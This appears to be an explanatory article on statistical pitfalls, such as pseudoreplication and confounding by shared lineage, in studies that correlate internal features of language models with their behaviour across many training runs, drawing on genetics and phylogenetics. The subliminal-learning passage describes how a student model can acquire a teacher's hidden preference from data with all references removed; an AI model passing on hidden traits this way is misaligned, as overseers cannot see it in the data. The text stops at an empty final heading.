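# Statistical pitfalls in linking internal features to model behaviour across many training runs

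## What it means to associate an internal feature with a behaviour across training runs

In an association study across training runs, researchers measure an internal feature and a behaviour in each of a set of separately trained neural networks, then test whether the two are correlated across the networks. Geneticists have used much the same design for about two decades in genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which look for genetic variants that are more common in people with a given trait. They encountered most of the design's statistical pitfalls first.

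Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained models work inside, still rarely compare many training runs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most work on circuits (the parts of a network that together carry out some task) looks at a single model, often at one point in its training. A finding from such work may be correct for that model but not for another trained in the same way.

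### Runs, seeds, checkpoints and features

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units (neurons) and many numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units act on one another. The weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them in many small steps as the model predicts the next word in many texts. A training run is the whole process from starting weights to final weights. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, so two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run.

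A fine-tune is a model made by training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. A model family is a group of models from one developer, typically in several sizes, that share much of their design, data and training recipe.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) supplied an early collection of models for this kind of work in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained Google's language model BERT 25 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. For five of the runs they also released 28 checkpoints each, which makes 165 sets of weights from 25 runs. They trained many models because a result from one set of weights holds for that model but may not hold for the procedure that produced it.

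The seed affects a network's internals more than test scores suggest. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. All ten scored between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each network, the researchers measured the distance between its responses to every pair of 1,000 test images, then correlated these distances between networks. In the layer where the networks agreed least, they shared only 44% of the variance. The researchers concluded that networks should be studied in groups and "treated similarly to experimental participants". An association study needs this variation, because a correlation cannot be computed if every run is the same.

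A feature is any measurable internal property of a model. It may be the activity of a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of the numbers a layer computes for a given input), or an attention pattern (a regularity in how one part of the network draws on earlier words). Many recent studies take their features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions are called latents, and researchers hope that each stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text. A large SAE has tens of thousands of latents.

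### The table and the regression

The data of an association study fit in one table, with a row for each of the N models and a column for each of the M features. The entry xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in model i. An additional column holds the behaviour score yᵢ, a number that summarises model i's behaviour on a fixed test, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. Researchers have to choose how to reduce each feature to one number per model. A common choice is the feature's average activation over a fixed set of prompts. The share of prompts on which the feature is active is an equally reasonable choice, but could give a different result.

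Here is such a table with invented numbers and N = 5:

| Model | x₁ | x₂ | … | x_M | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.10 | 1.9 | … | 0 | 52 |
| Run 2 | 0.20 | 0.4 | … | 0 | 61 |
| Run 3 | 0.30 | 1.1 | … | 3 | 58 |
| Run 4 | 0.40 | 0.7 | … | 1 | 70 |
| Run 5 | 0.50 | 1.6 | … | 0 | 69 |

With more columns than rows, an ordinary regression on all the features at once has no unique solution. The usual practice is to take one column at a time and fit a straight line:

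y = a + b·x + error

The intercept a is the predicted score of a model in which the feature is zero. The slope b is the difference in score that goes with a difference of one unit in the feature. Least squares gives

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the N models. For the first feature in the table, b is 43, so a model with 0.1 more of the feature scores about 4.3 points higher on average. Nothing in the formula makes this a causal statement. Raising the feature in a given model might do nothing to its score.

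The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the feature and the behaviour were unrelated among all the models the sample represents. It comes from dividing b by its standard error (the typical size of its chance fluctuations, here 12.3) and comparing the ratio with a t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, which here gives p = 0.04. Among 10,000 features unrelated to the score, roughly 400 would have a p-value this low or lower. This is different from a 4% chance that the association is a fluke.

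The calculation also assumes that the rows are independent, and its result depends heavily on the number of rows. A correlation of 0.5 between feature and behaviour gives p = 0.17 with nine models and p = 0.01 with 25.

### Many prompts in one model, or many models

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra gives the example of a neuron that activates when a model is about to produce French. Researchers can find such a neuron by running a single model on many prompts and checking whether the neuron's activity varies with the output, so each data point is a prompt. Whether models in which the neuron is more active produce more French is a separate question, which requires a dataset with one data point per model.

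The association within each model and the association across models can have opposite signs, and both can be correct. Suppose every model in a collection has a French neuron that always fires before French words. The models with the most French in their training data produce the most French, but they spread the neuron's function over many neurons, so this one is less active in them on average. The neuron's activity then correlates positively with French output within each model and negatively across models.

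It is tempting to think that a very large test can make up for a small number of models. It cannot, and the arithmetic is short. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores among runs, and σ the standard deviation of single responses within a run. If each of N runs answers K prompts, and the errors are independent, the variance of the average score is

τ²/N + σ²/(N·K)

More prompts shrink only the second term. If the true scores of nine runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the test has right-or-wrong answers with σ of about 50 points, a thousand prompts per run give a standard error of 2.07 points. A million give 2.00, and more prompts cannot lower it further. The standard error of a slope across models has a similar floor. Extra prompts don't add data points to the regression, but they make each x and y more exact, which helps because noise in x tends to pull b towards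 zero.

Biologists call the mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate it with a researcher who believes that male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing one male and one female brain five times each yields ten numbers, as does weighing the brains of five males and five females once each, but only the second set can be used to compare the sexes. The error is common even where people know about it. They examined 200 animal studies and found that 22% counted the sample size correctly, 46% counted it incorrectly, and 32% reported too little to tell.

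It helps to distinguish between what one measures, what one assigns a treatment to, and what one wants to draw a conclusion about. The sample size is the number of units that receive a treatment independently. Researchers don't assign features to models in an association study, so this rule has to be adapted. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines the unit as the level at which conditions are "independently re-rolled", which in simulation studies is usually the seed, and this definition carries over well. Everything below that level is "one experimental unit, observed a million times", and the safe course is to summarise each run by one number before doing any statistics.

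The evidence needed also depends on the population one wants to describe. Lazic and colleagues point out that comparing one outbred strain of mice with one inbred strain cannot show which kind is cleverer, however many mice are tested, because the claim is about strains and each kind is represented by only one. Similarly, 25 seeds of BERT can support a claim about BERT's training procedure, but a claim about language models in general needs data from models trained with many procedures.

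In recent papers on language models, the data can have far more rows than units. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses, but used the same 350 prompts across models and conditions. The paper estimates that the responses carried as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and that its published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. That correction accounts only for the repeated prompts. For a conclusion about models, the sample size would be eight, the number of variants in the audit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does better by stating its unit for each measurement, and warns that counting rows in one of them would inflate the sample more than a hundredfold.

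Small panels of models cause problems even when researchers choose the right unit of analysis. One popular method keeps every response and widens the standard errors to allow for clustering by model. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, panels of 11 to 20 models are too small for this method, and tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have a real rate of 8% to 12%. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends treating results from very few models as descriptions of only those models. This seems right, though it limits the conclusions of a field in which nine runs is a respectable number.

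### Genome-wide association studies

People differ at millions of known positions in their DNA. The most common difference is a single-nucleotide polymorphism (SNP), a position where some people have one chemical letter and others have another. Since everybody has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, geneticists can record a person's genotype at a SNP as 0, 1 or 2, the number of copies of the less common letter. The data for a genome-wide association study (GWAS) form a table with a row for each person, a column for each SNP and a final column for a trait, such as height or the presence of a disease.

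The GWAS primer by Uffelmann, Huang and colleagues (2021) describes the steps. Researchers collect DNA and trait data, read the genotypes, discard unreliable measurements, and use a reference panel to statistically fill in many unmeasured variants. They then fit a separate regression for each variant, in the same form as the one above, or a logistic regression if the trait is yes-or-no. The model also includes age, sex and ancestry, because people with shared ancestors may share both a variant and a trait even if the variant doesn't cause the trait. The conventional significance threshold is p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million, the approximate number of independent common variants in the human genome. Finally, the researchers look for the same association in a separate group of people.

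A genetic variant can be statistically significant but account for little of the variation in a trait. Pirinen's University of Helsinki course notes, *GWAS 1*, simulate a variant that lowers LDL cholesterol in a sample of 10,000 people. Each copy lowers it by about 0.45 standard deviations, and the p-value is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the variant accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in cholesterol between people. Effects in real studies are often far smaller, which is why some genome-wide association studies now include more than a million participants.

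The parts correspond as follows:

| GWAS | Association study across runs |
|---|---|
| Person | Trained model |
| Genotype at one variant (0, 1 or 2) | Value of one feature, x |
| Trait | Behaviour score, y |
| Ancestry | Lineage: shared weights, data, teacher models and recipe |
| Repeated blood tests on one person | More prompts to one model |
| Second group of people | Newly trained or otherwise separate models |

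Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) already made the comparison with genetics in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They use it to defend their method, which relates attention patterns to behaviour across 270 small models that classify strings of parentheses. Their example is the link between red hair and tolerance of painkillers, which correlational studies can detect without experimenting on genes.

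### Where the comparison with genetics fails

A person's genotype is settled at conception. A trait such as high cholesterol cannot change the genome (cancer cells are a partial exception), so when a variant and a trait go together, geneticists can rule out that the trait produced the variant. Training, however, shapes a model's features and behaviour at the same time. The pressure to behave in a certain way may create the feature, or the training data may produce both. In this respect a feature is more like a cholesterol level than a genotype. A feature can also be a leftover that the model doesn't need. Saphra describes image classifiers whose neurons respond strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, and which perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from forming. The seed, the data, the architecture and the training settings do come before both the feature and the behaviour.

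The columns are also hard to match across runs. A genetic variant has an address, a numbered position on a numbered chromosome, and when geneticists revise the genome map, they can usually convert old addresses to new ones with a standard tool. Neuron 347 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 347 in a run with a different seed. Researchers must first find the features in each model and then decide which ones correspond. Even two SAEs trained on the same model may disagree. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that 91.8% of latents in small SAEs had a match under a second seed, compared with 54.5% in large SAEs. A GWAS with columns like these would sometimes compare one person's chromosome 4 with another's chromosome 11, and researchers would not know when.

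Models also inherit differently from people. Each human parent passes on a reshuffled half of their genome, and over generations this breaks up chance combinations of variants, so that mostly those close together on a chromosome stay correlated. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's weights, so it inherits thousands of features together, including any unrelated to the behaviour of interest, with no reshuffling to separate them. Models can also closely resemble each other without direct descent. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that networks from the same family, with similar structure and training, were substantially more alike than networks from different families.

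Researchers can run experiments on models that nobody can run on people. They can train the same model again with a new seed, hold the data constant, or switch a feature off. Li and colleagues caution that editing is not always a clean test. They cite CRISPR gene editing, which can activate a gene that suppresses tumours, so experimenters end up selecting cells in which that gene's response is defective. Retraining is limited by the computation it requires. Each MultiBERTs run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that developers of large models rarely give outsiders intermediate checkpoints, and even more rarely let them see more than one training run.

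## Case histories from genetics: false associations caused by shared ancestry

Geneticists adjust for ancestry to guard against stratification, which is confounding that arises when ancestry groups in a sample differ in both a trait and how common a variant is. Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, retell a thought experiment about the genetics of chopstick use. Any variant that is more common in populations that eat with chopsticks will be associated with skill at using them, although the cause is cultural. The confounder can also be genetic. If one population has more of a variant that makes people taller, other variants that are more common there will seem to make people taller too.

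### Diabetes in Pima people

In a classic 1988 study, William Knowler and colleagues examined 4,920 members of the Pima and Tohono O'odham peoples of Arizona, who have very high rates of type 2 diabetes. Some participants carried a particular Gm haplotype, a set of neighbouring variants in antibody genes that people inherit together. About 8% of the carriers had diabetes, compared with 29% of the other participants. At face value, the haplotype or a gene close to it cuts the risk of diabetes by almost three quarters.

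The haplotype is common in Europeans and very rare in Pima people without European ancestors. Carriers therefore had more European ancestry on average than non-carriers, and people with more European ancestry were less likely to have diabetes. Knowler and colleagues had recorded how much of each participant's ancestry was Native American. When they compared carriers with non-carriers of similar ancestry, the association nearly disappeared.

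An invented example shows how ancestry alone can produce such an association. Suppose that of 1,000 people with no European ancestors, 10 carry the haplotype and 40% have diabetes. Of another 1,000 people with many European ancestors, 600 carry it and 10% have diabetes. Suppose also that within each group, diabetes is equally common in carriers and non-carriers. In the pooled sample, 64 of the 610 carriers (10%) have diabetes, compared with 436 of the 1,390 non-carriers (31%).

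Comparing like with like is the simplest correction, but it requires researchers to know which ancestry matters and to have recorded it.

### Lactase, height and genomic control

In 2005 geneticists reported a false association in a group that many studies treated as uniform. They compared 2,189 tall and short European Americans and found a strong association (p < 10⁻⁶) between height and a variant in the lactase gene, which affects whether adults can digest milk. The association became much weaker when they rematched tall and short participants by ancestry, and they found none among Poles or Scandinavians. The variant's frequency ranges from about 20% to 80% across Europe. According to a follow-up, *Discerning the Ancestry of European Americans in Genetic Association Studies* (2008), both the variant and height vary between people of north-western and south-eastern European ancestry.

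They had also tried the standard checks of the time, using 178 other variants in 368 of the participants, and these had detected no stratification. One of these checks was genomic control, which Bernie Devlin and Kathryn Roeder introduced in 1999. It assumes that ancestry affects the whole genome, whereas few variants affect the trait. The first step is to test many variants and compute a χ² statistic for each, which is the square of the slope divided by its standard error. If nothing is going on, half of these statistics should be below 0.455. The inflation factor is

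λ = median(χ²₁, …, χ²_M) / 0.455

and the correction divides every χ² by λ. With λ = 1.1, a χ² of 23.9 (p = 10⁻⁶) shrinks to 21.7 (p = 3 × 10⁻⁶).

λ describes the inflation of a typical variant, so it corrects poorly for the lactase variant, which is far from typical. In a sample drawn equally from two groups that differ in average height, a variant with a frequency of 20% in one group and 80% in the other gets about 70 times as much inflation as one with frequencies of 47% and 53%. Dividing both test statistics by the same λ barely corrects the first and overcorrects the second.

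The check also had little power. An estimate of λ from 178 independent variants has a standard error of about 0.17, which is too large to distinguish a true value of 1.1 from 1. Inflation, measured as λ − 1, is also proportional to the number of people, so a λ of 1.1 in 368 people becomes about 1.6 in 2,189.

The 2008 follow-up had more success in the same 368 people by using a panel of 300 markers for European ancestry, which detected the stratification and corrected for it. *Unappreciated subcontinental admixture in Europeans and European Americans* (2023) re-examined the association with height in about 19,000 people, adjusting for ancestry both across the genome and at the lactase gene, and confirmed that it was false. The same variant's association with body mass index remained after the adjustment, so a variant whose frequency differs greatly between populations can also have real effects.

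### Principal components and mixed models

Newer corrections start from a relatedness matrix K, which has an entry for every pair of people. Let gᵢₗ be person i's genotype at variant l (0, 1 or 2) and pₗ the variant's frequency. Over M variants,

Kᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₗ (gᵢₗ − 2pₗ)(gⱼₗ − 2pₗ) / (2pₗ(1 − pₗ))

Two people who share more variants than average, especially rare ones, get a positive entry in the relatedness matrix K. Researchers then compute the eigenvectors of K, called principal components. Each one gives every person a position along an axis of ancestry, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in relatedness lies along that axis. In a sample of Europeans, the first axis often runs roughly from north to south.

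One method adds the first J components to the regression as covariates:

y = a + b·x + c₁·PC₁ + … + c_J·PC_J + error

The slope b now depends only on differences between people that the J axes don't explain. In a sample of two populations, the first component indicates which population each person belongs to, so including it means comparing people within each population.

The linear mixed model uses the entire matrix:

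y = Xb + u + e, with u ~ N(0, s²K) and e ~ N(0, σ²I)

X holds the variant under test and covariates such as age, and b holds their effects. The vector u has one unobserved number per person, the combined effect of the rest of their genome. Nobody can measure u, but the model assumes that relatives have similar values, in proportion to their entries in K. The last term, e, is independent noise, since I is the identity matrix. Software first estimates s² and σ², then combines them into V = s²K + σ²I, the expected covariance of the trait between people, and finally computes

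b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

If s² is large compared with σ², a pair of identical twins counts as little more than one person.

Schraiber and colleagues show that these methods differ only in the weight that each gives to each axis of ancestry. If vⱼ is the jth eigenvector of K and dⱼ its eigenvalue, the slope for one variant is always

b = Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼᵀx)(vⱼᵀy) / Σⱼ wⱼ(vⱼᵀx)²

| Method | Weight wⱼ | Confounding that can remain |
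|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 1 for every axis | Along any axis |
| J principal components | 0 for the first J axes, then 1 | Along later axes, for example between close relatives |
| Mixed model | 1/(s²dⱼ + σ²) | Along any axis where it is larger than the eigenvalue implies |
| Both | 0 for the first J axes, then 1/(s²dⱼ + σ²) | Along later axes, if larger than the eigenvalue implies |

In simulated data from two populations with a large environmental difference, the mixed model produced too many false positives because the trait differed more between the populations than relatedness would predict. Adding a single principal component solved the problem. In simulated data from 20 populations with a branching history, principal components alone never brought the false positive rate down to the nominal 5%, but the mixed model did.

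Geneticists with large samples now often use both. However, giving an axis a weight of zero also discards any true effect along it, and researchers must guess which axes have unusually strong confounding.

### Comparing siblings

Full siblings have the same ancestors. Which of a parent's two copies of a variant each child receives is a matter of chance, so differences between siblings come close to a randomised experiment. For a pair of siblings,

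y₁ − y₂ = b(x₁ − x₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Anything that adds the same amount to both siblings' traits, such as the average effect of coming from northern Europe, cancels on the left-hand side. The method therefore needs no relatedness matrix and no guess about which axes of ancestry matter. However, it needs many pairs of siblings, and pairs with the same genotype at a variant contribute nothing to the estimate of its effect.

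### Natural selection on height

From 2012 on, several groups reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. They computed a polygenic score for each population,

Z = Σₗ βₗpₗ

where pₗ is the frequency of variant l in the population and βₗ its estimated effect on height. Scores rose from south to north more steeply than genetic drift, the random change of frequencies over generations, seemed able to explain. Most of the effect estimates came from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 separate studies with 253,288 participants. Each study had corrected for principal components. A study of about 17,500 sibling pairs found the same gradient, which seemed to rule out stratification.

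Two teams then repeated the analyses with UK Biobank, a single large study of British residents. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, used effect estimates from 336,474 people of British ancestry to test whether the scores of 19 European populations differed by more than drift would produce. For variants associated with height at p < 0.01, the test gave p = 10⁻²²⁰ with GIANT's effects and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with UK Biobank's. The signal vanished with effects estimated from UK Biobank siblings. Much of GIANT's signal came from weakly associated variants, since its p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁴ when the test included only variants that passed the strict genome-wide threshold.

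Yet the two datasets agreed closely on the effects of individual variants, with a genetic correlation of 0.94, and the small differences between them were systematic. In *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) subtracted the UK Biobank effect from the GIANT effect for about 1,650 variants. The difference was correlated with how much more common the variant was in Britain than in Tuscany (r² = 0.06).

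A bias this small matters because a polygenic score adds it up. Suppose stratification shifts each estimated effect by c times the difference in frequency between north and south, Δₗ. The difference in score between the two populations is then

Σₗ (βₗ + cΔₗ)Δₗ = Σₗ βₗΔₗ + c Σₗ Δₗ²

Ordinary errors in the βₗ partly cancel because they have both signs, but the squares in the last term are all positive, so they add up. With 1,700 variants and a typical Δ of 0.1, one variant contributes 0.01c and all of them together contribute 17c. A correction can therefore be good enough to identify individual variants but not good enough to sum over them.

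The sibling study should have been immune to population structure, and its agreement with GIANT had persuaded many people. But a software bug had left its released estimates strongly affected by that structure. Berg and colleagues had noticed oddities in the estimates before the original researchers confirmed the problem. For 1,201 of 1,642 variants, the evolutionarily older version appeared to increase height, when about half would be expected. In the corrected data, the split was even and the gradient was gone. Berg and colleagues also mention that, even without a bug, choosing variants from a biased study can introduce bias when siblings are used only to re-estimate the effects.

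The choice of sample seems to have mattered more than the statistical correction. Berg and colleagues also tested whether variants associated with greater height had recently become more common in Britain. In UK Biobank participants of British ancestry, they found no such trend, even without correcting for principal components (p = 0.6). When they used estimates from everyone of European ancestry in UK Biobank, they found a weak trend (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷) despite using a mixed model. This suggests that the mixed model did not fully correct for differences in ancestry in the more varied sample.

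There may still have been some selection. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) used a rank correlation to measure the same trend, and found 0.022 in an ordinary analysis and 0.012 in a comparison between siblings (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020). Sohail and colleagues had obtained 0.078 with GIANT's estimates.

### LD score regression

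An inflation factor above 1 can come from real effects as well as from stratification. Thousands of variants affect height, so even without stratification, more than half of all χ² statistics can exceed 0.455 in a large study. Genomic control would then weaken the evidence for real effects by dividing their test statistics by the inflation factor.

LD score regression separates the two sources by using the correlations between neighbouring variants, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium (LD). A harmless variant can be associated with a trait because it is correlated with a neighbour that matters, which is known as tagging. The LD score ℓⱼ of variant j is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. A variant with a high score has more neighbours to tag, and so more chances of tagging one with a true effect. Confounding by ancestry, on the method's central assumption,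 inflates variants equally whatever their LD score. The expected statistic is

E[χ²ⱼ] = 1 + N·a + (N·h²/M)·ℓⱼ

where N is the number of people, M the number of variants, h² the share of the trait's variance that the variants account for, and a the strength of confounding. Researchers plot χ² against LD score and fit a line. The slope reflects many small true effects, and an intercept above 1 reflects confounding. With N = 100,000, M = 1,000,000, h² = 0.5 and no confounding, a variant with an LD score of 20 has an expected χ² of 2, and one with a score of 100 has an expected χ² of 6. If ancestry were the only source of inflation, both would have the same expected value.

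Earlier work on height had used a two-variable version of this method as a safeguard, comparing variants' effects on height with recent changes in their frequency. The slope was clear and appeared to be evidence of selection. Berg and colleagues traced the problem to the assumption about ancestry. When natural selection removes a harmful mutation, it also removes harmless variants on the same stretch of chromosome. Fewer chromosomes then leave descendants, so drift is faster in regions with strong LD. Populations therefore differ more at variants with high LD scores, and some of the stratification contributes to the slope. Berg and colleagues found this pattern even between Irish and other British participants. In UK Biobank, the slope for height was about a third of its value in GIANT, and the intercept was no longer significant.

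### Bacteria

Bacteria are a closer parallel to fine-tuned models than people are, because a bacterium generally inherits a copy of almost its whole genome from one parent. Some species also exchange pieces of DNA fairly often, while others hardly ever do.

Tagging is much worse when organisms don't exchange DNA. Suppose 50 bacterial samples descend from an ancestor with a mutation that causes antibiotic resistance and 200 unrelated mutations, while another 50 descend from an ancestor with none of them. If the bacteria have exchanged no DNA since, all 201 mutations occur in exactly the same samples and have the same p-value. Collecting another thousand descendants of the same two ancestors would make all the p-values smaller but wouldn't show which mutation causes the resistance.

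A mixed model attributes most of the difference between the two groups to relatedness. This prevents 200 false positives but may also hide the resistance mutation. Sarah Earle and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 with a two-part method. They first run a mixed model to look for variants associated with the trait beyond what relatedness explains. They then split the background term u into contributions from the principal components, which in bacteria often correspond to particular lineages, and test each contribution. A significant component means that a lineage differs in the trait for some reason, and the variants most closely tied to that lineage become candidates. A lineage effect is less specific than an association with a gene, but it is a claim the data can support.

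The method was tested on resistance to 17 antimicrobials in 3,144 samples from four bacterial species, including the one that causes tuberculosis, and it recovered many known resistance mechanisms. Resistance is a favourable case, however, because single genes often have very large effects and strong selection makes the same resistance evolve repeatedly in separate lineages.

*Skin Infection Pathogenicity Associated with a Canine Microbiome Resident* (2026) compares *Staphylococcus pseudintermedius* samples from infections with samples that dogs carried harmlessly. The analysis combines a relatedness matrix with five principal components of the evolutionary tree, which account for 97.5% of the variance in the distances between samples. This should protect well against false positives, but it leaves little chance of finding a gene that makes one whole lineage more dangerous.

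### Species as data points

Biologists who compare species have an older version of this problem. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein imagined 40 species that, unknown to the researcher, form two groups of 20 close relatives. The groups separated long ago and have since drifted apart in two traits, say body size and brain size. Across all 40 species the traits are strongly correlated, but within each group they are not, so the correlation comes entirely from one difference between the two groups' ancestors.

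Felsenstein's remedy was to analyse differences that arose independently. Under Brownian motion, a model in which traits change by small random steps, the expected squared difference between two species grows with the time since they split. He therefore compared pairs of neighbours on the evolutionary tree and divided each difference by the square root of the total branch length:

(xᵢ − xⱼ) / √(tᵢ + tⱼ)

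The method then replaces each pair with an estimate of its ancestor and repeats the comparison further down the tree. Forty species give 39 contrasts, and a regression through the origin relates the contrasts in one trait to those in the other. In Felsenstein's example, 38 contrasts lie within the groups and only one compares the groups with each other.

Many biologists now use phylogenetic generalised least squares, which gives the same answer as Felsenstein's independent contrasts under Brownian motion. It uses the same equation as the mixed model, but each entry of K is the length of history that two species shared before they split. Schraiber and colleagues derive both methods from one general model of inherited traits. When they simulated Felsenstein's case with two groups of 100 species, ordinary regression gave more false positives the longer the groups had been apart, while phylogenetic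 generalised least squares kept false positives under control.

The correction relies on traits changing gradually. Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed in 2015 that tests for traits that are either present or absent can fail badly without such gradual change. For example, fur and the three small middle-ear bones occur together in mammals and in no other living animals. If each evolved once, in the ancestors of mammals, this is a single coincidence, no matter how many mammals are counted. The tests still tend to treat each descendant that has kept both traits as more evidence that the traits depend on each other.

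Josef Uyeda and colleagues made a similar objection for continuous traits in 2018. If two traits both make a large jump on one branch of the tree, the contrast across that branch is an outlier in both traits and can determine the slope almost by itself. Schraiber and colleagues reproduced this in their simulation, where the tree-based method produced more false positives as the jump grew. Adding the first eigenvector of K brought the false positive rate back under control because it removed the comparison between the two groups.

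That worked because they knew where the jump was. Uyeda and colleagues suggested adding an indicator for the part of the tree that a jump affected, but acknowledged that finding the right branches is difficult. Including an indicator for every branch is impossible, since the model would have more terms than species. Even if biologists choose the right branches, they cannot tell whether the two traits are causally linked if the jump happened only once. They need other lineages in which one of the traits changed independently.

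When the branches are unknown, eigenvectors can partly substitute for them. Schraiber and colleagues tried them on a study of gene activity in 18 species of fungi, which had looked for pairs of genes whose activity had evolved together. Fewer pairs remained significant as they added eigenvectors, up to ten. The share of those pairs whose proteins bind to each other rose until about the eighth eigenvector, which suggests that false positives were disappearing faster than true positives. But binding is only a rough guide to which associations are real, and eight eigenvectors use up much of the information in 18 species.

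## Surveys of released models: shared training lineage as a confound

The cheapest association studies use models that other people have already trained, and many are available. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. But many of these models are closely related, and related models tend to share both features and behaviour.

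One of the trees begins with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models in five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants, and 13 of them are quantised copies, which store the same weights less precisely. A survey that included all of these copies would count almost the same model many times. Across the whole site, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tune but about 120 million pairs of siblings, because a few popular base models have huge numbers of children. Researchers who need models with the same architecture in order to compare features will often end up choosing from one of these large families.

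### How models come to be related

The most closely related models share weights, as a fine-tune and its parent do. Developers also merge models by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes, so the merged model has two parents, and they cut large models down into smaller ones.

Models with unrelated starting weights may still have learned from the same text. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) grouped models by the similarity of their outputs and found that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from three organisations, were close together. All three had trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Google's PaLM and Gemini models were also grouped together, perhaps because a laboratory tends to reuse its data and training recipe.

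Models can also be related through a common teacher, which is less obvious. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs, and it can pick up traits never mentioned in those outputs. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from text with every reference to that animal removed. They named this effect subliminal learning and did not find it between models with different starting weights.

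Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested how teacher and student models must be related for subliminal learning to occur. They fine-tuned small Pythia models to favour an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained student models on those sequences. Control students were trained on numbers written by the unmodified model. The table gives the share of students whose preference for the animal was stronger than that of every control, and how much stronger it was than that of the matching control.

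| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer evidently doesn't require shared starting weights, though here they made it far more common and far stronger. The percentages come from a sweep over many training settings, so they are better for ranking the conditions than for predicting how often transfer happens in practice. The ranking also depends on the kind of distillation. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, the preference transferred in all four conditions, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. Two students of one teacher can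 therefore be related even if they started from unrelated base models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns to shift its activations in a particular direction, with much the same effect as adding the teacher's own direction for the trait. If that is right, a teacher can pass on an internal feature and a behaviour together, and an association study would then find the two in every student and nowhere else.

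### A correlation produced by two families

Suppose researchers survey 100 models, 50 from each of two families, and record whether each model has a certain feature and shows a certain behaviour.

| | Feature and behaviour | Feature only | Behaviour only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 50 |
| Family B | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 50 |
| Pooled | 37 | 13 | 13 | 37 | 100 |

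In family A, 45 of the 50 models have the feature and 40 show the behaviour. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 45 × 40 / 50 = 36 models to have both, which is the number observed. In family B, 5 of the 50 models have the feature and 10 show the behaviour, so the expected overlap is 5 × 10 / 50 = 1, which also matches the number observed. Once we know a model's family, knowing whether it has the feature therefore doesn't help predict its behaviour. The behaviour occurs in 80% of family A and 20% of family B, with or without the feature.

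In the pooled table, however, 74% of models with the feature show the behaviour, compared with 26% of the others. The correlation is

(37 × 37 − 13 × 13) / (50 × 50) = 0.48

and the test statistic is χ² = 100 × 0.48² = 23.04, which gives p = 0.0000016. A researcher who corrected for testing 10,000 features, with a threshold of 0.000005, would still report this one.

Membership of family A has a correlation of 0.8 with the feature and 0.6 with the behaviour, which gives the correlation of 0.48 between the feature and the behaviour (0.8 × 0.6). With only two families, any feature that differs between them will correlate with any behaviour that differs between them, and the correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative. Among thousands of features, many will differ between the families.

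The remedy is to compare like with like, as Knowler and colleagues did for diabetes. For example, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test subtracts the expected overlap from the observed overlap in each family and adds up the differences, which here gives (36 − 36) + (1 − 1) = 0. A permutation test also controls for family if researchers shuffle the behaviour labels only within each family. Both methods require knowing which family each model belongs to, so neither corrects for unidentified subfamilies.

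### Effective sample size

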